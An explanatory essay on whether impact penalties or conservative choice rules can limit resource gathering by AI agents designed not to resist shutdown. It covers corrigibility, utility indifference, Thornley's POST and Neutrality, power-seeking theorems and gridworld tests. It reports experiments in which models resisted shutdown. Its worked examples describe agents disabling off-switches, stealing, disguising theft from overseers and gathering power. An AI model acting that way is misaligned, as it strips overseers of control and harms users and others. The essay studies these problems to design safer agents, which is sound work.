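# Can impact penalties or conservative choice rules cap resource gathering by AI agents that do not resist shutdown?

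## What do shutdown neutrality, impact penalties and conservatism each try to do?

Shutdown neutrality is a property that some researchers want to train into AI agents, which are systems that choose their own actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. An agent with this property never uses resources such as money, time or computing power to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. The purpose is to keep developers in control, since they may give an agent the wrong goal and can fix the mistake only if the agent lets them switch it off.

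Neutrality does not limit what the agent does while it is running. A neutral agent may still gather resources, meaning that it acquires more money, compute, energy, access or influence than its task needs. Other research offers possible limits: penalties on the agent's impact, rules that keep its choices close to familiar ones, and simple budgets. Researchers developed these largely separately from the work on shutdown, and few published papers study any of them together with neutrality.

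### The shutdown problem

An agent can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, because most goals go better if the agent is still around to pursue them, and a capable agent can work that out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is quoted in *The Shutdown Problem*, a 2024 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the worry into a small formal problem. Their agent maximizes expected utility: it has a function that assigns a number to every outcome, and it takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The programmers write one such function, U_N, as a first and possibly mistaken attempt at stating what they want, and a second, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They then have to combine the two into a single function U that meets five conditions:

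1. U gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it reason to build other agents, or successors to itself, only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximizes U_N.

The paper does not find a function that meets all five conditions. None of them limits resource acquisition, and the fifth encourages it, since money and compute help with almost any goal U_N might contain.

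Researchers disagree about how pressing the problem is. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usual arguments need substantial further assumptions before they support a forecast of catastrophe. In the most thorough experiment Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 (all since replaced by newer models), resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that the task involved no significant harm, and that a team at Google DeepMind later removed the behaviour in three models by telling them exactly how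 to shut themselves down. That is a fair reading of these tests, but the design problem remains, because a developer would want the agent to accept shutdown for a more reliable reason than the wording of a prompt.

### Utility indifference

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to give the agent a fixed utility for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that this goes wrong in both directions. If the number is too low, the agent will pay to prevent the press; if it is too high, the agent will pay to bring the press about, perhaps by behaving badly enough that the programmers reach for the button. Stuart Armstrong's older method, utility indifference, replaces the fixed number with a compensating term f that depends on the agent's action a:

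- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does
- f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

With this correction, an action has the same expected value, E[U_N | no press, a], whether or not the press comes, so the agent will not sacrifice any value to change the chance of a press. But for the same reason, before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent chooses exactly as a U_N-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody will, which causes two failures. Suppose that a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, which has an expected value of 10 because the coin has landed heads in every case without a press. When writing software for heavy machinery, the same agent will not accept any inconvenience to make the machinery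 obey shutdown commands, which breaks the fourth condition. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article on the method, attributes this second failure to the minus sign in the compensating term, because whatever makes shutdown go worse also raises the compensation, and the two cancel.

### From POST to Neutrality

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing the comparison between long and short runs instead of balancing it. It suggests training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown, and two trajectories are the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps. The agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences here are defined by behaviour,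 so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other.

POST needs what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives small improvements to one side. People seem to have these gaps. For example, someone torn between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown stays torn when the accountant's salary goes up by a dollar. Ordinary indifference is not enough, as Thornley showed in *The Shutdown Problem*, because it ends when either option gets slightly better or worse. Take a long run that earns $5, a long run that earns $4, and some short run. If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the $5 run, it must prefer the short run to the $4 run. That is a preference between runs of different lengths, which POST rules out.

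Agents at work in the world rarely choose between definite trajectories, since they cannot be sure when shutdown will come. They choose between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories. Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same run lengths, however different the probabilities themselves. Thornley extends POST accordingly: the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. The proof adds three assumptions about competent agents:

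- The agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. POST leaves all outcomes of different length unranked, so the agent cannot rank two lotteries with no run length in common.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- If it has a preference between any two lotteries whose run lengths overlap only in part, it also has one in the clearest cases of that kind. Thornley then sets out six such cases, beginning with a sure $3 in a one-step run, which the agent would have to prefer in a circle. So it has no preferences of this kind at all.

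Thornley argues that preferences between same-length lotteries are enough to guide a competent agent, because it faces no other kind. An agent that gave some run length a probability of zero could never raise it again by updating on evidence, and would accept absurd bets against that length. A competent agent therefore gives every length some probability under every action, so it can have a preference between resisting and allowing shutdown and need not pick at random.

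The agent's preference depends on a condition that Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. For example, if a shop gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour, a customer with no preference among the flavours will not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. More generally, suppose the agent has no preference among the parts of lottery X, and lottery Y has matching parts, none better than its counterpart in X and at least one worse. Under this condition, the agent prefers X, however the two lotteries spread probability over their parts. Thornley expects ordinary training to produce this trait, because an agent wastes its user's resources when it spends them on shifts the user does not care about.

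To get neutrality, we divide each lottery into parts by run length. The agent has no preference between parts of different length, so the condition against costly shifts applies to them. If X is at least as good as Y at every run length and better at one, the agent reliably chooses X, regardless of how each option affects the odds of an early shutdown.

### Allow or Resist

In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. It can allow this or resist, which takes effort that would have made one paperclip. If it doesn't resist, it makes 1 paperclip before being shut down, or 1 and then 2 more if it survives. If it resists, it makes 0 before being shut down, or 0 and then 2 if it survives.

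| Option | Total if the run lasts one step | Total if it lasts two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because Resist has an expected value of 1.8 and Allow has 1.2. The neutral agent compares the options separately for short and long runs. Allow gives 1 rather than 0 in a short run and 3 rather than 2 in a long one, so the agent allows shutdown. Resist's only advantage is a higher chance of a long run, which the neutral agent ignores.

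Thorstad objects that this reasoning contains a well-known mistake. A tax-dodger might argue that, jailed or not, he is better off keeping his money, and forget that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a parallel case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for a fee, and replies that the mistake depends on a preference that the neutral agent lacks. The car's owner would rather pay and keep the windshield intact than save the money and have the windshield smashed. The paperclip agent does not prefer a two-step run with 2 paperclips to a one-step run with 1, because those runs differ in length.

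The reply answers the charge of irrationality, but a neutral agent can still give up a lot of reward. In a small grid game that Thorstad describes, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent picks between the two lengths at random, even if the longer run would bring in far more coins. The more coins the longer run offers, the larger the expected loss, and it has no upper limit. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax. Adding a second restraint to limit resource gathering will cause a further loss.

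### Two further conditions

Neutrality alone does not yield the conclusion that the agent never resists. Thornley needs two more conditions.

**Resisting shutdown is costly.** For every way the agent can resist shutdown, it has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every run length and better at one or more. The rationale is that resisting uses up time, energy or compute that the agent could have spent on its goal.

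**Maximality.** The agent never picks an option that it disprefers to another available one, and it chooses at random among whatever is left.

Each way of resisting shutdown has an alternative that allows shutdown, and Neutrality implies that the agent prefers that alternative. Maximality then implies that the agent never chooses to resist, whatever other options it has. A parallel condition on what the agent loses by seeking shutdown implies that it does not try to get itself switched off.

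Thornley thinks the cost condition holds in almost all situations but discusses two kinds in which it fails. In one kind, the agent prevents shutdown by accident. For example, it might build its paperclip factory in the most convenient spot, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. It has wasted no resources on resisting shutdown, so it has no better alternative. The remedy is ordinary safety engineering, with several separate ways to switch the agent off.

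In the other, harder kind of case, the agent takes its own successful resistance as a sign that it is powerful, and so expects 10 paperclips in the second step of the resulting long run, where it previously expected 2. Allow still does better in a short run (1 against 0), but Resist now does better in a long one (10 against 3), so Neutrality gives no verdict. Thornley replies that surviving after using very few resources on resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore choose the form of resistance that uses the fewest resources, which in Thornley's example raises the chance of a long run from 0.1 to 0.1001. The reply is plausible, but it rests on what agents are likely to believe, whereas the earlier steps are proofs from stated conditions.

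A trained system may also satisfy any of these conditions only roughly. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents towards POST but still describe Neutrality as "theorized" to keep agents from resisting shutdown.

### Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't rank two options when one is better at some run lengths and worse at others, which is the case for nearly every investment. In Thornley's example, an agent that manages a user's bank balance can choose Exploit or Invest. Exploit earns $1 at the first step and nothing at the second. Invest earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Exploit earns more if shutdown comes early and Invest earns more if it comes late, so an agent with Neutrality alone has no settled way to choose.

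Neutrality+ fills the gap. It is the stronger rule that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of different run lengths. Write u_l(X) for the expected utility of option X given that the run lasts l steps, and p(l | X) for the probability of that length if the agent chooses X. The two rules then rank options by different sums:

- Expected utility: the sum over l of p(l | X) · u_l(X)
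- Neutrality+: the sum over l of u_l(X)

The second sum is meaningful only if utilities at different lengths share a common scale. Developers can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles, such as one that pays an extra dollar if the run turns out short and one that pays an extra dollar if it turns out long. A dollar then counts equally in short and long runs. On that scale, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Thornley reports this result but not the sums. Another scale would make the agent act as if early shutdown were rare, or common, but no scale would make it act as if its own actions changed the odds.

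The derivation uses Neutrality, the common scale, transitive preferences and a weak version of the independence axiom from standard decision theory. Thornley first posted the paper in May 2025. The abstract of the July 2026 revision still states that POST "together with other conditions" implies Neutrality+.

In the Allow/Resist case, the sums are 4 for Allow and 2 for Resist, so Neutrality+ favours Allow, as Neutrality does. In the variant where resistance is a sign of power, the sums are 4 for Allow and 10 for Resist, so Neutrality+ favours Resist, while Neutrality leaves the choice open. These sums are not in Thornley's paper, and they assume that a paperclip counts equally at each length.

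An agent built on Armstrong's utility indifference method plans as if shutdown will not come, so it will put money into a ten-year project just before a near-certain shutdown. An agent with Neutrality+ can instead plan as if shutdown is likely, but it plans as if it has no influence over when shutdown happens. Thornley concedes that some of the trouble with the coin and the arm remains for agents that can bind themselves in advance.

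### What a second mechanism would add

A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown, and extra money or compute usually helps at many of those lengths. In another of Thornley's cases, a neutral agent steals $2 for its user when it could have earned $1 honestly, even though the theft makes early shutdown almost certain. People can switch such an agent off afterwards, but it will already have the money. This is why a second mechanism that directly limits resource gathering would be useful.

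An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own abilities, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. One version, the attainable-utility penalty, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, so a large gain in power lowers the reward even before the agent uses that power.

Conservatism covers any choice rule that keeps an agent near actions that are familiar or safe in the worst case. One example is a quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the single best action. The base distribution is a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. Quantilizers are appealing here because human-like actions rarely involve grabbing enormous resources.

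A resource budget is an explicit limit on what the agent may hold or spend. Developers can enforce it by blocking actions that would exceed it, by building it into the reward, or by switching off an agent that goes over, though a neutral agent would not give up anything to avoid being switched off.

POST is compatible with at least impact penalties. According to Thornley, agents that satisfy POST can have almost any preferences among runs of the same length, provided that resisting shutdown still puts them at a disadvantage. A developer could therefore include an impact penalty in those preferences, but would have to check that the penalty does not give some way of resisting shutdown an advantage over every way of allowing it.

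Soares and colleagues were sceptical of penalty terms in general, though they had in mind penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the shutdown button. They argued that a penalty leaves the original motive intact, so the agent will look for routes that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The objection also applies fairly strongly to resource gathering. Neutrality removes the motive to prolong a run, but an impact penalty leaves the motive to acquire resources as strong as the agent's goal makes it. A quantilizer is less open to this objection because it does not look for the best action, although with a very small q it comes close to doing so.

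## Does an agent that accepts shutdown still gather resources?

An agent that accepts shutdown will still gather resources if they help with its goal and nothing else it cares about counts against taking them. Shutdown neutrality doesn't limit what an agent acquires during a run. It also removes a reason for restraint that an ordinary agent has, which is the prospect that people will switch it off. In Thornley's Work or Steal case, a neutral agent behaves worse than an ordinary agent with the same goal.

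### Work or Steal

The agent manages money for a user. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one that leaves more in the user's bank account. At the first step it can work, which adds $1, or steal, which adds $2. The chance of shutdown before the second step is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. If it is still running at the second step, it adds another $100 whichever it chose, and then the run ends.

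| Option | Total if the run lasts one step | Total if it lasts two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (probability 0.01) | $101 (probability 0.99) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (probability 0.99) | $102 (probability 0.01) | $3 |

An agent that maximizes the expected balance chooses to work, because $100 is far more than $3. The neutral agent compares the options separately for short and long runs. Stealing leaves the user $1 better off in both, so the neutral agent steals. An agent with Neutrality+ also steals, since its sums are 2 + 102 = 104 for stealing and 1 + 101 = 102 for working.

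Thornley does not calculate the size of the lost deterrent, but it follows from the same numbers. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown by 0.98, and early shutdown costs $100, so the threat of shutdown lowers the ordinary agent's expected gain from stealing by $98. That agent would steal only if theft brought in over $98 more than honest work, while the neutral agent will steal for one extra cent.

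Other deterrents still work on a neutral agent. Suppose a thief always has to pay back the $2, whatever the run length. Stealing then leaves the agent with $0 in a short run or $100 in a long one, while working leaves it with $1 or $101, so the agent chooses to work. With these amounts, repayment deters the agent if it happens more than half the time at each run length. So people can influence a neutral agent by taking away something it values within a run, but not by threatening to end the run.

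Neutral agents may also protect themselves against things that stop them but don't count as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so that a neutral robot will still take care in traffic. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot knows that the signal will come at the fifth step. If it crosses a busy road at once, it is equally likely to cross safely and get a total utility of 4 or to be hit by a car and get 0, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap, it loses one step but is certain to get 3. Being hit doesn't count as shutdown, so both options give runs of the same length, and the robot waits because the average utility is higher.

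This is sensible behaviour in a robot, but it also gives a neutral agent a motive to acquire spare hardware or backup power. Thornley does not mention that a power cut by the overseers also counts as an accident under this definition if they don't send the signal. The agent may therefore use resources to guard against such cuts. Developers would need to define shutdown so that it covers every method they might use in an emergency.

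### Thornley's three replies

Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a downside of neutrality and gives three replies. The first is that any approach short of full alignment, meaning an agent that always does what people want, will lead to some choices that people dislike. That is true, but it doesn't excuse neutrality here, because an ordinary agent with the same imperfect goal would work instead of stealing.

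The second reply is that the downside is limited, because an agent that makes a bad choice then lets people shut it down. I find this more persuasive when the ordinary agent has another option.

If the agent can also disable the off switch for 50 cents, the chance of early shutdown falls back to 1%. Stealing and disabling the switch then has an expected total of $1.50 + 0.99 × $100 = $100.50, slightly more than the $100 from working. The ordinary agent therefore steals and resists shutdown, while the neutral agent steals and leaves the switch alone. The threat of shutdown restrains an ordinary agent only while it cannot cheaply disable the switch.

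Thornley's third reply is that people can retrain the agent after shutting it down. Suppose they train it to care about avoiding illegal actions as well as about the bank balance, so that the utility of stealing at the first step falls from 2 to 0. Stealing now scores 0 in a short run and 100 in a long one, against 1 and 101 for working, so the neutral agent chooses to work. Thornley argues that developers could repeat this until they had removed all the bad effects of recklessness. Only POST would then have to be right the first time, which would partly answer the common worry that developers have to get an agent's goals right on the first critical try because a misaligned agent won't allow a second.

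The reply works well for a $2 theft that somebody notices and can refund. It works less well in three other kinds of case:

- If gathering is fast, the agent may have taken a great deal before anyone can act. Retraining changes what it does next and does not bring back what it took.
- If gathering is hidden, developers don't know that they have anything to correct.
- If gathering is irreversible, shutdown comes too late for whoever bore the loss. The agent may have spent the money, read confidential files or driven a competitor out of business.

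Retraining may also miss other ways to get the same result. For example, suppose the retrained agent finds a legal but outrageous fee that it can charge customers. The fee brings in $2 and makes shutdown 99% likely, the same payoff and chance of shutdown as the original theft, so the agent charges it. Another problem is that the stolen money goes to the user, who may be both the best placed to notice the theft and the least motivated to report it.

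### Do most goals favour gaining power?

Work or Steal is an invented case whose agent cares only about money. The wider worry is that gaining power helps with so many goals that agents will tend to do it whatever their developers intended. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a formal model of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and several later theorems about power-seeking build on that model.

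They model the world as a finite set of states that an agent moves between by its actions, with a reward attached to each state. Their measure of power is the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from where it stands:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent could obtain starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

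For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are best for most reward functions. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. By their definition, an action tends to be optimal if at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that when the environment has certain symmetries, actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal and to increase power.

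The shutdown result holds because an agent can never leave the shutdown state. Suppose an agent can end up in shutdown or in one of two other states, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids it in the other four. With 99 alternatives, shutdown has the highest reward in one of every hundred orders. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximize their average reward over time, and illustrate it with Pac-Man, where an immediate death cuts the player off from thousands of other outcomes.

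None of these theorems is about money or compute. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally when, or whether, power-seeking disempowers others. Their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments. Turner and colleagues also describe one environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

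Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the shutdown result to agents in situations unlike their training. They start with a reward function that favours shutdown in the new situation, then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, the swapped function favours staying on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that this makes shutdown unlikely only if training leaves both functions equally probable. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either, even if it has never seen one. This also supports Thornley's third reply, since training against one kind of theft should discourage others. But it may do less to discourage lawful ways of taking too much.

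### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the inference from results about shutdown to claims about resource gathering. He writes that Turner and colleagues suggest "without extended argument" that their results extend to resource accumulation. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to answer one possible argument for this extension, that an agent needs as many resources as possible to keep its options open. Gallow also finds that very capable agents may favour keeping options open, but he argues that disempowering humans could close options off, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The theorems do already concern power, but only in the sense of the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want in order to help people or save the whales.

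Thorstad also questions whether counting reward functions can predict behaviour at all. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would make Dreamland an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reply that a clever agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, but this gives up the assumption that the number of states matters, which the argument about shutdown also needs.

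A related objection is that an agent's preferences under reassigned rewards don't show what it came close to preferring. Someone who helps an old lady across the road might have preferred to rob her if they had different values, but that doesn't mean they came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to their options doesn't change this.

These objections are strong against the claim that almost any advanced agent will try to take over the world, which is Thorstad's main target. They matter less for the narrower question of whether neutrality limits gathering, because a simpler argument, which doesn't count reward functions, shows that it does not. Suppose that an agent can acquire some resource under three conditions:

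1. Acquiring it costs the agent nothing that it values, at any run length.
2. The agent can leave the resource unused.
3. At one or more run lengths, the resource lets the agent do better without doing worse at any other.

The agent can then follow whatever plan it would have followed without the resource, and improve on that plan for at least one run length. Neutrality therefore implies that it takes the resource. This argument does not appear in the published work on neutrality, but it uses only Thornley's definition.

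It also shows how much depends on the agent's other preferences. The first condition fails if the agent dislikes breaking the law or harming people. Thorstad makes a similar point: money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The condition also fails if gathering leaves the agent worse off in shorter runs and better off only in longer ones. Neutrality then doesn't settle the choice, and under Neutrality+ the agent weighs the early loss against the later gain, as it would for any long-term investment.

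A neutral agent with good enough values might therefore gather very little. But developers want neutrality because they may fail to give an agent good values, and in that case neutrality by itself does not limit how much the agent gathers.

### Is being able to switch the agent off enough?

There is a serious argument that an agent that accepts shutdown doesn't need a second mechanism. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) acknowledge that such an agent could still seek power in other ways, but argue that "the damage would likely be limited" because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed. They add that the agent would not deceive people to avoid shutdown, and so would not hide its intentions until it had enough power to act on them.

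They offer this as a reason for concentrating on shutdown, but their theorems are about whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. In one result, if every nearly optimal way of acting leads to shutdown within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, ways of acting that are even closer to optimal lead to shutdown within N + 1 steps on average. This holds unless the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. A limit on running time limits gathering only if something also limits how much the agent can acquire at each step.

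Their definition of accepting shutdown is also fairly weak. They compare it with a stricter standard from Carey and Everitt, which requires an agent to always shut down on request, to make sure that people ask it to shut down whenever continuing would do more harm than good, and to never cause harm by shutting down. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not guarantee the first two requirements. An agent can meet their definition while resisting for a time or influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it eventually shuts down.

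Thornley's Neutrality does more to rule out resistance, but it does not make an agent volunteer information. Suppose that reporting its own theft would take a little effort and would only make early shutdown more likely. For any given run length, reporting would then leave the agent slightly worse off, so Neutrality implies that it won't report. It would need some other reason to be honest, such as a preference for keeping its user informed.

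Neutrality does give some protection against concealment. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can build a robot that will later resist shutdown on its behalf. Building it secretly carries a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, while building it openly carries a 99% chance but uses slightly fewer resources. The neutral agent builds it openly, because it won't spend resources on secrecy that only helps it stay on. By the same reasoning, it won't spend resources hiding a theft from its overseers merely to avoid shutdown.

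A neutral agent may still have reasons other than avoiding shutdown to hide a theft. Suppose the victim of an open $2 theft gets the money back 90% of the time, so the theft is worth 20 cents on average. For 50 cents, the agent can disguise the transfer and cut the chance of recovery to 10%. The disguised theft is then worth $1.80 − $0.50 = $1.30 on average, which beats the $1 from honest work. If these figures hold at every run length, the agent disguises the theft. It does this to keep the money, but the disguise also makes the theft harder for overseers to notice. Gunter and colleagues' remark about hidden intentions covers only deception that aims to avoid shutdown.

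Their argument for limited damage therefore depends on several assumptions:

- On detection, someone must notice the gathering, recognize it as a problem and be willing to stop it. The agent must also be off when it appears to be off.
- On speed, people must notice and act before the agent has acquired a dangerous amount. The shutdown mechanism must still work by then, and nothing the agent has acquired may block it by accident.
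- On reversibility, people must be able to recover most of what the agent took and undo what it did with it. Switching off the agent must also end the gathering, which it may not do if the agent has handed work to others.

If an agent gathers resources at a steady rate, the lasting loss is roughly that rate multiplied by the time people take to notice and stop it, multiplied by the share of the resources that nobody can recover. The figures below are invented, and each middle row changes one assumption from the first row.

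| Case | Rate per hour | Time to notice and stop | Share lost for good | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close supervision | $1,000 | 25 hours | 20% | $5,000 |
| Hidden gathering | $1,000 | 721 hours | 20% | $144,200 |
| Fast gathering | $100,000 | 25 hours | 20% | $500,000 |
| Irreversible gathering | $1,000 | 25 hours | 100% | $25,000 |
| All three together | $100,000 | 721 hours | 100% | $72,100,000 |

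Because the factors multiply, a moderate failure in each can produce a very large loss, and an agent that reinvests its gains would cause a larger loss than a steady rate suggests. Gunter and colleagues' argument is convincing for an agent that works in a closely watched account where people can reverse every transaction. A second mechanism would add little there and might make the agent less useful. It would help more where supervision is slow or unreliable, because limiting how much the agent can gather reduces the loss even if nobody notices in time.

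## Can an attainable-utility penalty be built into a neutral agent?

A developer can add an attainable-utility penalty to a neutral agent and keep it neutral, as long as the penalty doesn't favour resisting shutdown. Money, compute and access help with most auxiliary goals, so a large gain in any of them should incur a large penalty. How much resource gathering this prevents depends on the penalty's weight. A neutral agent may need a much higher weight than an ordinary one, because the prospect of shutdown doesn't deter it.

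### How the penalty works

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed the penalty for cases where developers have given an agent a slightly wrong reward function. In their example, the designers of a factory robot can correct its goal, but by then it may have broken expensive equipment. The designers can't list every kind of damage in advance, so they have the robot preserve its ability to pursue many different goals. Breaking the equipment would interfere with many of those goals, probably including the one the designers should have chosen.

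The agent never pursues these auxiliary goals. It only estimates how well it could. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the highest total reward, discounted over time, that the agent could get on that goal after taking action a in state s. The agent compares this attainable utility with Q_i(s, ∅), the value after it does nothing for one step:

- PENALTY(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|
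- SCALE(s) = the sum over all i of Q_i(s, ∅)
- Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the main task, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by SCALE keeps the auxiliary goals' arbitrary units from affecting the result.

As an invented example, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 4 on the first and 6 on the second if it did nothing. SCALE is then 10. Honest work gives the agent a little money and raises the scores to 5 and 7.5, so PENALTY is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the scaled impact is 0.25. Theft also gives it the login details for someone else's account and raises the scores to 10 and 15, so PENALTY is 6 + 9 = 15 and the scaled impact is 1.5. The penalty applies even if the agent never uses the account, which is why it might limit resource gathering. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*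 (2022), presents the method as part of an attempt to build agents that have limited impact and don't seek power of their own accord, even if nobody has fully solved alignment.

### The gridworld tests

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the penalty in five gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. In four of them the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and each task had one side effect that the reward function didn't mention:

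- **Options:** the agent pushes a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out.
- **Damage:** the agent bumps into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** the agent disables its off-switch. If it doesn't do this within two steps, shutdown comes before it can reach the goal.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back on the belt to break.
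- **Interference:** the agent stops a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The experiment compared seven agents, including a standard agent with no penalty. The full method used a model of the world to look nine steps ahead, and compared waiting the whole time with acting once and then waiting. The model-free version learned by trial and error and compared only a single step. Three more versions each changed one design choice. One compared the agent's abilities with those it had at the start, another compared them with those it would have if it had never acted, and the third penalized only losses of ability.

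The seventh agent used relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. It penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues show that this method is a special case of theirs, with one auxiliary goal for each state and a penalty only on losses.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
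|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

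A pass means that the agent achieved the best available outcome. In Correction, that meant leaving the off-switch alone and never reaching the goal.

The off-switch task shows why the penalty should count gains as well as losses. An agent that waits will soon be off and unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases its abilities compared with waiting. The full method penalizes this increase, but relative reachability and the losses-only version do not, so they fail the task.

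The model-free version also counts gains, but its one-step comparison is too short. After waiting one step, the agent still has time to disable the switch, so it appears to lose almost nothing by waiting. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. At the γ of 0.996 used in the tests, the shutdown comparison gives a penalty of 250.

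The other failures come from the baseline. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, a rescued vase counts as a change as long as it stays intact, so the agent collects its reward and lets the vase break. If the baseline is the starting state, every later change counts, even one the agent didn't cause, so the agent stops the pallet. The full method avoids both problems because its baseline at each step is what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

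None of these tasks involves gathering money or compute, but they do rule out some designs. A penalty on losses alone can't limit resource gathering, since extra money mostly makes more states reachable and more goals achievable. The original form of relative reachability has this defect. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tasks if it also counted gains and used their baseline.

### Where the penalty goes in a neutral agent

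The penalty goes into the agent's preferences between runs of the same length, which POST leaves almost entirely free. For each run length l, the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step:

u_l(X) = the expected sum, over the l steps, of reward − λ · PENALTY / SCALE, given option X and a run of length l

Neutrality and Neutrality+ then apply to these values as before. According to Thornley, the requirement that resisting shutdown have some downside for the agent rules out, in practice, only an agent that values resistance for its own sake. Attainable utility must also be measured with some care, because an agent that counts shutdown as a loss of ability may come to care when it is shut down.

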